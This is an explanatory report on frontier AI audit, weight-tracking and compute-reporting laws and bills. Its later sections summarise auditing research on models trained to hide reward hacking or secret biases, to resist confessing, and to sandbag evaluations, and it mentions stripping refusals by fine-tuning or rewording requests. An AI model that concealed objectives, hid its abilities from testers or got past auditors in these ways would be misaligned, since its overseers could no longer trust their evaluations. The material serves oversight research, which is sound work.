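# Mandatory third-party audits of frontier AI developers, and duties to track model weights and report training compute

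## The three measures and where they came from

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the largest AI models, and most of what outsiders know about the safety of those models comes from the companies themselves. Since 2023, campaigners, researchers and legislators have proposed three ways for outsiders to check on the companies. The measures require companies to undergo independent audits, account for who holds copies of a model, and tell a government how much computing power they used to train it. Some of these requirements are now law in a few places, some were law briefly, and many exist only in bills.

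### Weights, compute and frontier developers

An AI model of this kind is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called *weights*. Training adjusts the weights until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model or train it further, for instance so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. Copying the file leaves the original in place, so a developer can lose control of a model while still having its own copy. The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes the weights for anyone to download, while the developer of a *closed-weight* model keeps them and has customers send requests to machines it controls.

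*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations (roughly, single additions or multiplications). FLOP/s is a rate, the number of these operations per second. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, contains the text of a 2024 California bill that sets one threshold for models trained with more than 10^26 operations and another for computing clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size, running at full capacity, would need 10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about twelve days, to reach the first threshold. Real clusters run below their theoretical maximum, so they would take longer.

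A figure like 10^26 is a *compute threshold*, and a *frontier developer* is a company that trains a model above the threshold in the relevant law. SB 53, which California enacted in 2025, uses the same number. Under its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the compute total includes the original run and any later training by the developer, and a company comes under the law as soon as it starts a run that it intends to take past the threshold. Most of the heavier duties fall on a "large" frontier developer, one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

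Outsiders see little of any of this, including how much compute developers use. In April 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, wanted to show how far OpenAI's GPT-4 had outgrown earlier models. OpenAI had released no compute figure, so the institute had to use an estimate from Ben Cottier of the research group Epoch. SB 53 has not changed this, because the report that a developer must publish with each new model covers its release date, languages, intended uses and so on, but not compute. The company therefore decides, at least initially, whether it is over the compute threshold. The legislature seems to have noticed the problem. It told the state's Department of Technology, which must recommend updates to the definitions every year, to consider whether anyone other than the developer can verify who is covered.

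It is even harder to find out where weights are held. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights, but the list of what they must publish does not include who holds copies. *Exfiltration*, the unauthorised copying of weights out of the developer's control, counts as a reportable incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. That clause does not require a developer to report a theft that has not killed or injured anyone.

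The public gets more documents about safety itself. A large developer in California publishes its *safety framework*, a written plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, along with summaries of its risk assessments. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, but these are exempt from public-records requests. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and other organisations complained in a September letter to Senate leaders that neither the public nor lawmakers have "any meaningful insight" into what the models can do or whether companies keep their own commitments. That somewhat overstates the problem in California, but the developer writes all of its safety documents itself. The law forbids materially false statements in them but doesn't require anyone outside the company to check them.

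### How the measures fit together

A mandatory third-party audit requires a developer to open its records to an independent body, which reports on whether the developer is as safe as it claims. A weight-tracking duty requires a developer to know where the copies of its model weights are and to report any loss, so that a government can find out who holds the model. A compute-reporting duty requires a developer, or the company that rents it the chips, to tell the government about training runs above a set size, so that the government knows who is conducting them.

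The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that third-party assessment could reduce the conflicts of interest in a purely internal review and bring in wider expertise. It also warns that tests that reliably measure what assessors want to measure remain notoriously hard to build.

An audit duty also needs a test for which companies it covers. Legislators settled on compute, usually combined with company size. The Future of Life Institute had argued for compute early on because it is easier to measure than talent, data or algorithms, and because a few suppliers make the chips. Governments can therefore use compute reports to identify which companies to audit.

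What the auditor finds, though, concerns a model in its developer's hands. Much of what makes a closed-weight model safe to offer sits on the developer's own machines: filters on requests, monitoring of users, the power to cut off an account. None of that travels with the weights. If someone copies them, the audit report may still describe the developer accurately while telling its readers rather little about the danger from the model. Weight tracking is how a government would learn that this had happened. (With an open-weight model there is nothing left to track once the developer has published it, so an audit has to come before publication to do much good.)

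Nobody has to adopt the measures as a set, and on the whole governments haven't.

### From an open letter to state laws

All three ideas appear in one sentence of *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the Future of Life Institute's open letter of 22 March 2023, which called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. Its signatories wanted an auditing and certification system, tracking of "large pools of computational capability", and watermarks to help trace leaked models. The institute's *Policymaking in the Pause*, published on 12 April 2023, spelled out what governments should do.

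The audit proposal there went further than the American state laws that followed. Accredited third-party auditors would have had to certify a high-risk system before anyone could deploy it. To be certified, the developer would have had to show that it had taken appropriate steps against the system's risks and disclosed any that remained. Under the compute proposal, governments would have required a completed risk assessment for access to large amounts of computing power, monitored its use in data centres, and made chip suppliers and cloud companies verify their customers' identities. Chip firmware would have alerted regulators to unauthorised large training runs.

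The Institute had less to offer on weights. It was responding to the leak of LLaMA, a Meta language model with restricted access, onto the internet in early March 2023. When the brief came out, Meta still did not know who had leaked it. The Institute proposed requiring developers to watermark their models so that they could recognise them, either by hiding a mark in the weights or by training the model to give a particular response to a secret trigger. A watermark helps a developer prove where a copy came from once it has been found, and perhaps sue the leaker, but it does not help find copies.

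SB 1047 was the first serious attempt to write the package into American law. It drew on Executive Order 14110, President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, as the legal blog Inside Global Tech noted. That order had already required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations. The bill contained a version of each measure. Developers would have had to report the theft or escape of a covered model's weights to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours, even if no one had been harmed. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who used enough compute to train a covered model and assess whether they intended to train one.

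One subdivision of the bill would have required each developer of a covered model (over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs) to hire a third-party auditor every year from 1 January 2026 to check its compliance with the bill's safety duties. The auditor would have had access to unredacted materials and produced a signed report on the developer's steps to comply, any instances of noncompliance, and the company's internal controls. The developer would have had to publish the report with redactions, and the Attorney General could have demanded the full version. Auditors who knowingly misrepresented something material, or who recklessly broke the audit rules, would have faced civil penalties.

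The audit was formally a compliance check, but developers' duties included taking "reasonable care" to implement appropriate safeguards, so an auditor could hardly have avoided judging whether those safeguards were good. Oddly, the duty to hire an auditor began a year before the state agency's deadline of 1 January 2027 for issuing binding audit rules.

The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to whom the bill covered. He argued that a threshold based on cost and compute could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be at least as dangerous as the large ones. He also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed that safety protocols must be adopted and that the state could not wait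 for a catastrophe. He wrote nothing about audits, so the veto is poor evidence that he opposed them. In September 2026 he signed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, that set rules for AI auditors. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

SB 53 followed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It kept the 10^26 threshold, the sort Newsom had complained about, but replaced the computing-cost test with a company-revenue test. It dropped the compulsory audit, even though California's own AI policy working group had recommended third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Instead, a large developer must describe its approach to using third parties to assess risk and disclose with each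 new model how far such evaluators were involved. A developer that involved none could apparently comply by saying so.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, explains the reasoning behind the law. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the law leaves them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies gain the means to verify their claims. Verification looks like the weaker half so far, and the report lists a stronger system of evaluation and assessment among the things California still needs.

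New York has a similar law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the legislature passed it in June 2025, the governor signed it on 19 December, and an amended version became law on 27 March 2026. The amendments brought it close to California's text. The original version covered developers based on their compute spending, and also covered models made by *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the final version drops both provisions and adopts the $500 million revenue test.

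An audit clause was dropped here as well, though accounts differ on when. MultiState places it in the bill as introduced, while the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that the state passed an audit requirement and then removed it after months of negotiation under heavy industry influence. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that no American law required a frontier developer to undergo an outside audit until Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026.

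The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require audits of the very largest developers, identified by their revenue and AI spending (PolicyRisk, *HR9925*). It has not passed, and one of its sponsors was rewriting it as of 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

| Instrument | Threshold | Main duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
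| Executive Order 14110 (US, 2023) | 10^26 FLOP | Report large training runs to the federal government | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in computing costs | Annual audit; report weight theft; check cluster customers | Never law: Newsom vetoed it |
| Export rule on model weights (US, January 2025) | 10^26 FLOP, closed-weight models only | Obtain a licence before sending weights to many countries | Lapsed: the Commerce Department dropped it in May 2025 |
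| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission | In force; this duty has applied since August 2025 |
| SB 53 (California) | 10^26 FLOP; $500 million revenue for "large" developers | Publish a safety framework and model reports; report incidents | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | As SB 53 | Much as SB 53 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | As SB 53 | As SB 53, plus an annual compliance audit for large developers | Takes effect 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |
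| SB 813 and AB 1405 (California) | No compute threshold | Auditors must register; no duty on developers to hire one | Newsom signed both in September 2026; registration duty not yet in effect |
| FRONTIER Act (US House bill) | 10^26 FLOP; for audits, also $5 billion revenue and $10 billion AI spending | Retain a licensed independent verifier | Not law; under revision |

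## What an audit checks: obedience to a safety plan, or the quality of the plan

In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary AI accord with President Trump. The accord relied largely on measures such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). An auditor asked to assess safety could do at least three quite different jobs.

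A *compliance audit* checks whether a developer follows the law and its own safety framework. The auditor reads the company's commitments and searches its records for evidence that staff kept them. In an *adequacy assessment*, an outsider judges whether the framework and its safeguards are good enough. In an *external evaluation*, people independent of the developer test the model itself, for instance by trying to make it help with a cyberattack.

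Suppose the only commitment on biological weapons in a developer's framework is to give each model a written biology exam before release and hold it back if it scores above 90%. The latest model scores 85%, the head of safety signs the form, and the company releases it. A compliance auditor who finds the exam, the score and the signature has to pass the company.

An assessor judging whether the plan is adequate could still fail it. The company hasn't explained why it set the danger threshold at 90%, a written exam may be a poor measure of whether the model can coach someone through laboratory work, and the framework has no plan for customers who get around the model's refusals. An external evaluator who tested the model for a week might also get it to explain a dangerous procedure just by rewording the request. The company could still pass a compliance audit, because it followed its plan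 even though the plan was too weak to keep a dangerous model off the market.

Conversely, a company that promises five tests and runs only four has a deviation to explain, even though its model is probably better tested than that of a company that fully complied with a weaker plan. If the law requires only compliance with the plan, companies have some reason to promise less.

### Illinois: the developer against its own plan

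Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. He complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass anything similar, according to WTTW's *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, creates a compliance audit but does very little to require developers to track model weights or report training compute.

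The audit duty applies to "large" frontier developers, which the Act defines, as California does, by the 10^26 threshold and $500 million in revenue. From 1 January 2027, these companies must also file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency, which will publish a list of those that have filed. A company that fails to file risks a penalty of $1,000 a day.

The duty to have a safety framework starts a year later, on 1 January 2028. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the developer's safeguards, and the risks from its internal use of models. It covers only *catastrophic risk*, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model must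 contribute by giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

So the legislature specified which subjects a plan must cover and let companies decide what to say about them. A developer has to describe how it sets its thresholds, but it may set them as high as it likes. The company with the biology exam would comply if it also wrote something about the other subjects. It could violate the Act by exaggerating the exam's value, because the Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

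The first audits are due from the same date as the framework, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large, whichever is later, and they recur every year. By then most of these companies will have been publishing frameworks under California's law for two years, so auditors should have past frameworks to review.

The auditor checks compliance with section 10 of the Illinois Act. That section covers the framework, the report a developer publishes with each new model, the summaries of internal risk it sends to the state (every three months unless it specifies another reasonable schedule), and the ban on misleading statements. Safety incident reporting is in section 15 and whistleblower protection is in section 20, so the Act's text does not require the auditor to check whether the company reported an incident within the required 72 hours.

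The audit report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied". It must describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, recommend ways to improve compliance, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. It must also identify who worked on the audit, disclose any conflicts of interest they had and how they managed them, describe the methods and information they used, and include the lead auditor's signature.

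The review of internal controls comes closest to a judgement of quality. It must cover whether the senior staff in charge have real authority, so an auditor could report, for example, that the head of safety has no power to delay a launch. But the recommendations are about compliance, and an auditor who thought a danger threshold was far too high would have no duty to report that.

The auditor gets all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The access clause contains nothing specific about interviewing staff or using the models.

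Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency agency and the Attorney General. It may redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but it must describe and justify what it removed. It must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward.

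State officials therefore get the same version as everyone else, even if they ask for more. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, would have let the Attorney General demand the full report. In Illinois an official who thinks a company has blacked out too much has no procedure in the Act for contesting it. (Oddly, the Act exempts from public-records requests any *unredacted* audit report in these officials' possession. The drafters seem to have expected that one might reach them some other way, perhaps in litigation.)

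Only the Attorney General can sue. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These amounts are 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold, and negligible for the largest developers. The penalties apply to developers, not auditors. A critical audit report isn't a violation, but a developer's failure to follow its own framework is. An auditor who records such a failure may therefore be giving the Attorney General evidence.

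A developer that expects to miss a commitment can avoid breaching it by deleting it first, because the Act lets developers change their frameworks at any time if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The auditor would presumably still hold the developer to the old text for the months when it applied, and the public justification might be embarrassing. But the Act sets no minimum standard for rewritten commitments.

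On external evaluation the Act goes no further than California's law: a developer describes its approach and discloses how far outsiders took part.

### The FRONTIER Act: two kinds of check

A bill in Congress would add an assessment of the safety plan's adequacy. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with four colleagues from both parties, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts frontier developers into tiers by revenue and AI spending, and each tier carries the duties of those below it. The $5 billion and $10 billion thresholds apply only to the adequacy assessment, while the compliance audit has much lower thresholds.

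| | Illinois: large developer | FRONTIER Act: large developer | FRONTIER Act: very large developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money test | Over $500 million revenue in the previous calendar year | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in the previous 36 months | Over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI spending in the previous 36 months |
| Outside check | Annual compliance audit | Annual compliance audit | The same audit, plus ongoing adequacy assessment with a report at least every six months |
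| Start (or 90 days after the company qualifies, if later) | 1 January 2028 | One year after enactment | One year after government licenses the first verifier with room for a client |
| Maximum fine | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |

The spending test matters for companies that have raised a lot of money and sold very little. A laboratory with $100 million in sales over three years and $3 billion in AI spending would be subject to the federal audit but not the Illinois one. These companies must also have passed the compute threshold, which the introduced text misprints as 10 multiplied by 26. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office gives the intended figure, 10^26. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the compute and money thresholds by regulation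 but not lower them.

The bill's compliance audit shares most of its wording with the Illinois one. Under both, the auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework and reports on the same matters, and the company publishes a redacted copy within 30 days. The federal auditor would have a wider right of access than the Illinois auditor, covering staff and systems as well as documents.

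The larger difference is that the Under Secretary would have to issue minimum requirements for the contents of a framework within 180 days of enactment. If those requirements were demanding, the company with the biology exam could no longer pass the audit by following an easy plan it had written for itself. If they only repeated the bill's list of subjects, the company would be in much the same position as in Illinois.

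The framework would have to cover how the developer *carries out* the use of a third party to assess its risks and safeguards. That wording seems to imply that the developer uses one, whereas Illinois only requires developers to describe their approach to external evaluation. The bill doesn't specify which tests the third party should run.

#### How the licensed verifiers would work

An *independent verification organisation* (IVO), a private body licensed by the Under Secretary, would carry out the adequacy assessment. An applicant for a licence would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan setting out its proposed benchmarks, metrics and methods, how it would prescribe corrections and check that companies made them, and how it would keep its methods up to date.

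Once hired, the IVO would judge the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards, including for models the company uses only internally. It would send each report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time. The company would have 14 days to tell the IVO what it had done or planned to do about the recommended corrections, and the IVO would then have seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that was enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company would have to send the government a response that included this opinion, and publish the report with redactions. Officials could see the full report on request and review redactions that looked too broad.

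If the IVO concluded from new information that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have to report this within seven days rather than wait for the six-month deadline. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time.

An IVO could not stop a release, and the bill does not make weak safeguards a violation in themselves. This part of the bill sets daily fines for developers that, for example, fail to hire an IVO, refuse it access, miss a deadline or misrepresent something in the response. Whether a company had to make the corrections would depend on regulations that the Under Secretary would write later.

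If an IVO determined that a model fell short of the bill's standard in a way that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then order the developer to suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use. The Secretary could also act without a referral.

A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would lapse after at most 45 days. The company would get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too imminent. It could apply for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. Violating either kind of order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and a person who did so wilfully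 could go to prison for up to ten years. These orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

"Imminent" may cover more than it appears to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, which describes the timing of the risk rather than the catastrophe. Under a literal reading, a model that could help make a weapon today is a present risk, whether or not anyone is planning an attack. A Secretary could use that reading to act early, but a company's lawyers would argue, with some justification, that it erases the difference between an emergency and an ordinary shortcoming.

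#### Where the bill stands

The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as pending there. Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections. The new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, 2026). Bills that have not passed by then lapse, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce this one.

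On 19 November Trahan released a summary, but not the full text, of an updated bill that would leave stricter state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The details here are from the July bill, and some may change.

The new majority doesn't make a law likely soon. The law firm Crowell & Moring sees interest in frontier safety bills in both parties, but warns in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) that divided government leaves their scope and timing uncertain. AP reported that Trump, who could veto the bill, has encouraged the industry to police itself.

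### Benefits against catastrophe

An IVO would have to judge whether a developer's safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as levels at which a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. That reads like a comparison of expected values. If B is the expected benefit, and each kind of catastrophe i has probability p_i and would cause a loss L_i, the safeguards are acceptable when

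B > p_1 × L_1 + p_2 × L_2 + ...

As an invented example, suppose a model brings $50 billion of benefit a year, and the only catastrophe to consider is a pandemic that kills a million people. At $10 million per life, the loss is $10 trillion. The expected yearly loss equals the benefit when the probability of the pandemic is $50 billion / $10 trillion, or 0.5% a year. A verifier who estimates the probability at 0.1% would pass the developer, and one who estimates it at 1% would fail it.

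No obvious measurement would settle that disagreement. There is no long record of AI-caused pandemics from which to calculate a frequency, so the verifier has to estimate the probability from four parts: the chance that someone tries, that the safeguards fail, that the model's help makes the difference, and that the attack works. External evaluators can test the safeguards and learn something about how much the model helps, but estimating how many people want to start a pandemic is a job for intelligence agencies. If the verifier knows each part only to within a factor of three, the product could be off by a factor of 81 in either direction, which in this example would be much larger than the difference between passing and failing.

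The bill also doesn't specify whose benefits count, or what the model should be compared with. Much of the apparent $50 billion in benefits would go to the developer's shareholders and customers, while the pandemic would reach people who had never used the model. If a rival already sells a model that is nearly as good, the new one might add only a small part of that $50 billion. The developer knows most about the expected benefits and has a strong incentive to estimate them generously.

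The bill's definition also compares a model's total benefit with its total expected loss. Suppose the expected loss is $40 billion, and a $10 million safeguard would cut it to $4 billion. Any sensible safety rule would require the safeguard. Under this definition, the developer passes without it, because the $50 billion benefit exceeds the $40 billion loss. The more useful a model becomes, the more danger the definition allows. The Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for assessments, so a regulation could perhaps fix this flaw in the definition.

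A private verifier could still apply the standard in clear cases. If novices get past a model's safeguards in an afternoon, and tests show that the model then gives expert help with a weapon, few people would need a figure for B. In less clear cases, IVOs would probably replace the formula with checkable items, such as a list of dangerous abilities, the safeguards each one calls for, and the kind of attacker those safeguards must withstand. The IVO, in writing its plan, and the Under Secretary, in approving it, would then decide how much risk is acceptable.

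That approval requires the Under Secretary to find that every element of the plan is adequate "to ensure" that the models the IVO assesses reach the acceptable level. No assessor can ensure that, because it doesn't run the company, so a cautious official could reasonably refuse every application. The duty to hire an IVO begins only after the first licence, so if every application were refused, no developer would have to undergo an adequacy assessment.

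### Whether to wait for standards

Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, made a general version of this complaint at a panel on 1 December. He argued that lawmakers first need to define what an AI audit would measure and against which standards, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). He suggested drawing on established bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization for objective ways to document compliance.

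A compliance auditor can measure a developer against the statute and the developer's own framework, but has no agreed method for doing so. Illinois requires "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase that comes from financial auditing, but the Act does not identify any for AI safety. Auditors could borrow many methods from other industries, since checking whether a manager signed a form before a launch is much the same task in any of them. Vague promises are harder to check. If a framework commits the company to "appropriate" safeguards, an auditor can hardly find that the company broke that commitment.

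The objection is much stronger for adequacy assessments, as the trouble with the benefit test suggests. An international standard could specify how to run and document a test, but it would not by itself settle how much pandemic risk the public should accept, and a committee of engineers and company representatives has no special right to decide that.

The FRONTIER Act would license several verifiers and let them develop the methods. Fathom, an organisation that supports the bill, praises it for building a competitive marketplace of independent verifiers. The government would compare the plans that applicants propose, set a minimum standard, and withdraw a licence when technology had made an IVO's methods obsolete, rather than fix one set of tests in law. There is a decent case for this. Models change quickly, so a test that is useful this year may be too easy next year, and verifiers who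 must assess real companies will find the faults in their methods sooner than a committee would on paper.

Competition improves a product when customers want a better one and can recognise it, though, and here the customer is the company under assessment. It may prefer the verifier with the easiest methods. The bill's main defence is that an IVO can lose its licence if models that it verified turn out to fall short, unless it had pointed out the problem and recommended adequate corrections. (Lawsuits would add little pressure, since the bill shields licensed IVOs from almost all claims over catastrophes.)

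Failures of that kind may take a long time to appear. Suppose a lax IVO approves five developers, each with a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, which most people would find intolerable. The chance of no catastrophe in five years is 0.99^25, or about 78%, so the lax IVO would probably have the same clean record as a rigorous one. A regulator who waited for disasters to find out which methods work would learn slowly, and only after severe harm had occurred.

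A better tool in the bill, which its sponsors' summary doesn't mention, is the Under Secretary's power to order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. The government could use this to have a second IVO examine the same developer without seeing the first one's conclusions. If the two agreed, they could still both be wrong, since they might have missed the same problem. But if one passed the company with the biology exam and the other failed it, the Under Secretary would know within months that at least one IVO's methods needed work.

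## What auditors need to see, and how far their conclusions can be trusted

Two verifiers who examine the same developer might also disagree because one had more access. Illinois entitles its auditors to documents, and the FRONTIER Act would add access to staff and systems. Much also depends on which version of the model the auditor can use, for how long, and with which company records available.

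### What each kind of access reveals

Most outside testers have *black-box access*: they can send the model requests and read its replies. They could ask the model that scored 85% on its maker's biology exam harder questions, reword the ones it refuses, and report any dangerous answer. A dangerous answer is solid evidence, but testers learn much less from getting none, because a filter may have blocked the answer or different wording might have produced it.

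Testing a version without safeguards removes the first of those doubts. Many developers have a *helpful-only* model, which hasn't been trained to refuse, and they can switch off the separate filters on requests and replies. If the helpful-only version can't coach someone through laboratory work, the released version probably can't either. If it can, public safety depends on the safeguards, and the tester knows to attack those next. The model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before answering, can also show whether it lacked the knowledge or declined to use it.

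*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes two deeper kinds of access. *Grey-box access* gives the evaluator some of the numbers behind the model's replies, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. Suppose a model would pick the right option in a multiple-choice question 60% of the time. An ordinary reply shows only whether the model was right that time, so an evaluator would need about a hundred replies to estimate the 60% to within ten points. The probabilities give it in one query, at least for a model that answers without reasoning first. Grey-box access also includes *fine-tuning*, or further training on the evaluator's own data. If a little fine-tuning enables a model to do a dangerous task it previously failed, the model probably already had the ability, though training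 can also teach something new.

With *white-box access*, an evaluator can inspect and change everything inside the model, including its *activations*, the numbers the network computes as it runs. Activations may contain signs of knowledge or deception that never appear in the model's replies. According to Charnock and colleagues, no external evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed-weight model as of January 2026, so the case for it depends on work with open-weight models.

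To find out what the company did, which none of these methods reveals, an auditor needs records and interviews with staff. Training records show whether the model was trained on material about dangerous pathogens. Test logs might show that the company ran its biology test four times and reported the lowest score. A release checklist shows that the head of safety signed it, and an interview might reveal that she signed after the company had announced the launch date. For a compliance audit, such evidence is usually more useful than access to the weights.

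It also protects against what *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls an *abstraction error*, in which an auditor draws a conclusion about the whole company that is true only of the part examined. An auditor who tests only a developer's well-guarded public chatbot would miss that staff may be using a more capable internal version with fewer restrictions, or that the company may be storing the weights carelessly. Records of how the company used its computing power can help auditors find models that nobody mentioned.

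### Searching for planted secrets

Researchers test auditors with *auditing games*, in which one group plants a secret in a model and another tries to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue *reward hacking* and to conceal that objective. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in the scoring used to train a model instead of doing what its developers want. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the objective. Outsiders can therefore uncover an objective that a model has learned to hide, but four teams are too few to show how often they would.

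People who have learned the answer can't play again, so later researchers have used AI agents as the auditors. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the same challenge to an agent that could chat with the model, analyse data and use tools for examining the model's internals. In their headline result, the agent won 42% of the time.

Sheshadri and colleagues then built a much larger game. They made 56 versions of an open-weight model from Meta, each with one of 14 secret behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess when questioned, and the models rarely did. An AI investigator examined every version 16 times with each set of tools. It submitted ten guesses after each attempt and won if any of them was right.

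The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58% of the time with the best tool, which had a second AI model write many varied prompts. Tools that examined the model's internals did worse than the best prompting tools. One of them lowered the success rate to 22.3%, partly because it led models to report faults they didn't have and sent the investigator after false leads.

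This is evidence against assuming that deeper access always makes a better audit, but it doesn't show that deep access is useless. In one set of model versions with a bias against AI regulation, the investigator found the bias in one of 16 attempts by chatting, in eight with a tool that sorts activations into recognisable topics, and in 15 with a prompting tool. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, was a fairly small model, and it often failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. The best prompting tools also fed the model text in formats that an ordinary chat window doesn't allow, so an auditor with only a customer's access could not have used them.

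The investigator's success rate varied greatly with how the models had been trained. Averaged across the tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time against models that had learned their secret behaviour from documents describing it and had weaker training against confessing. The rate fell to 22.2% for models that had learned from examples and had stronger training against confessing. Nobody knows which group a frontier model with an accidental fault would resemble. Such a model might be harder to audit than either group, because narrow training of this kind leaves traces that a fault picked up gradually may not leave.

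A staged game is also easier for the auditor than a real audit. This investigator knew there was a secret to find and could make nine wrong guesses without penalty, whereas a real auditor would soon lose the job if nine of the ten faults it reported were imaginary. All 56 models had something planted in them, so the overall score doesn't measure how often the same methods would raise a false alarm about a harmless model.

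A model may behave differently when someone is testing it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) found that a team of auditors could not reliably tell models that hid their abilities from harmless ones. Seeing a model fail at a dangerous task therefore supports a weaker conclusion than seeing it succeed, because the model might do better outside the test.

### Four levels of assurance

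Readers of an audit report need to know how much the auditor accepted without checking. Brundage and colleagues propose stating this as one of four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs). Their cost figures are rough guesses, and their dates for the upper levels assume heavy investment in the technology.

| Level | What the auditor does | What the auditor still takes on trust | Feasible when (estimated January 2026) | Rough cost |
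|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Tests one system for weeks or a few months; reads selected documents; interviews a few key staff | Most of what the company says, including that it has no other relevant systems | Already feasible | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Spends months on several systems with grey-box access; repeats some company tests; reads decision records; interviews staff across departments | That the parts not sampled resemble the parts sampled, and that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
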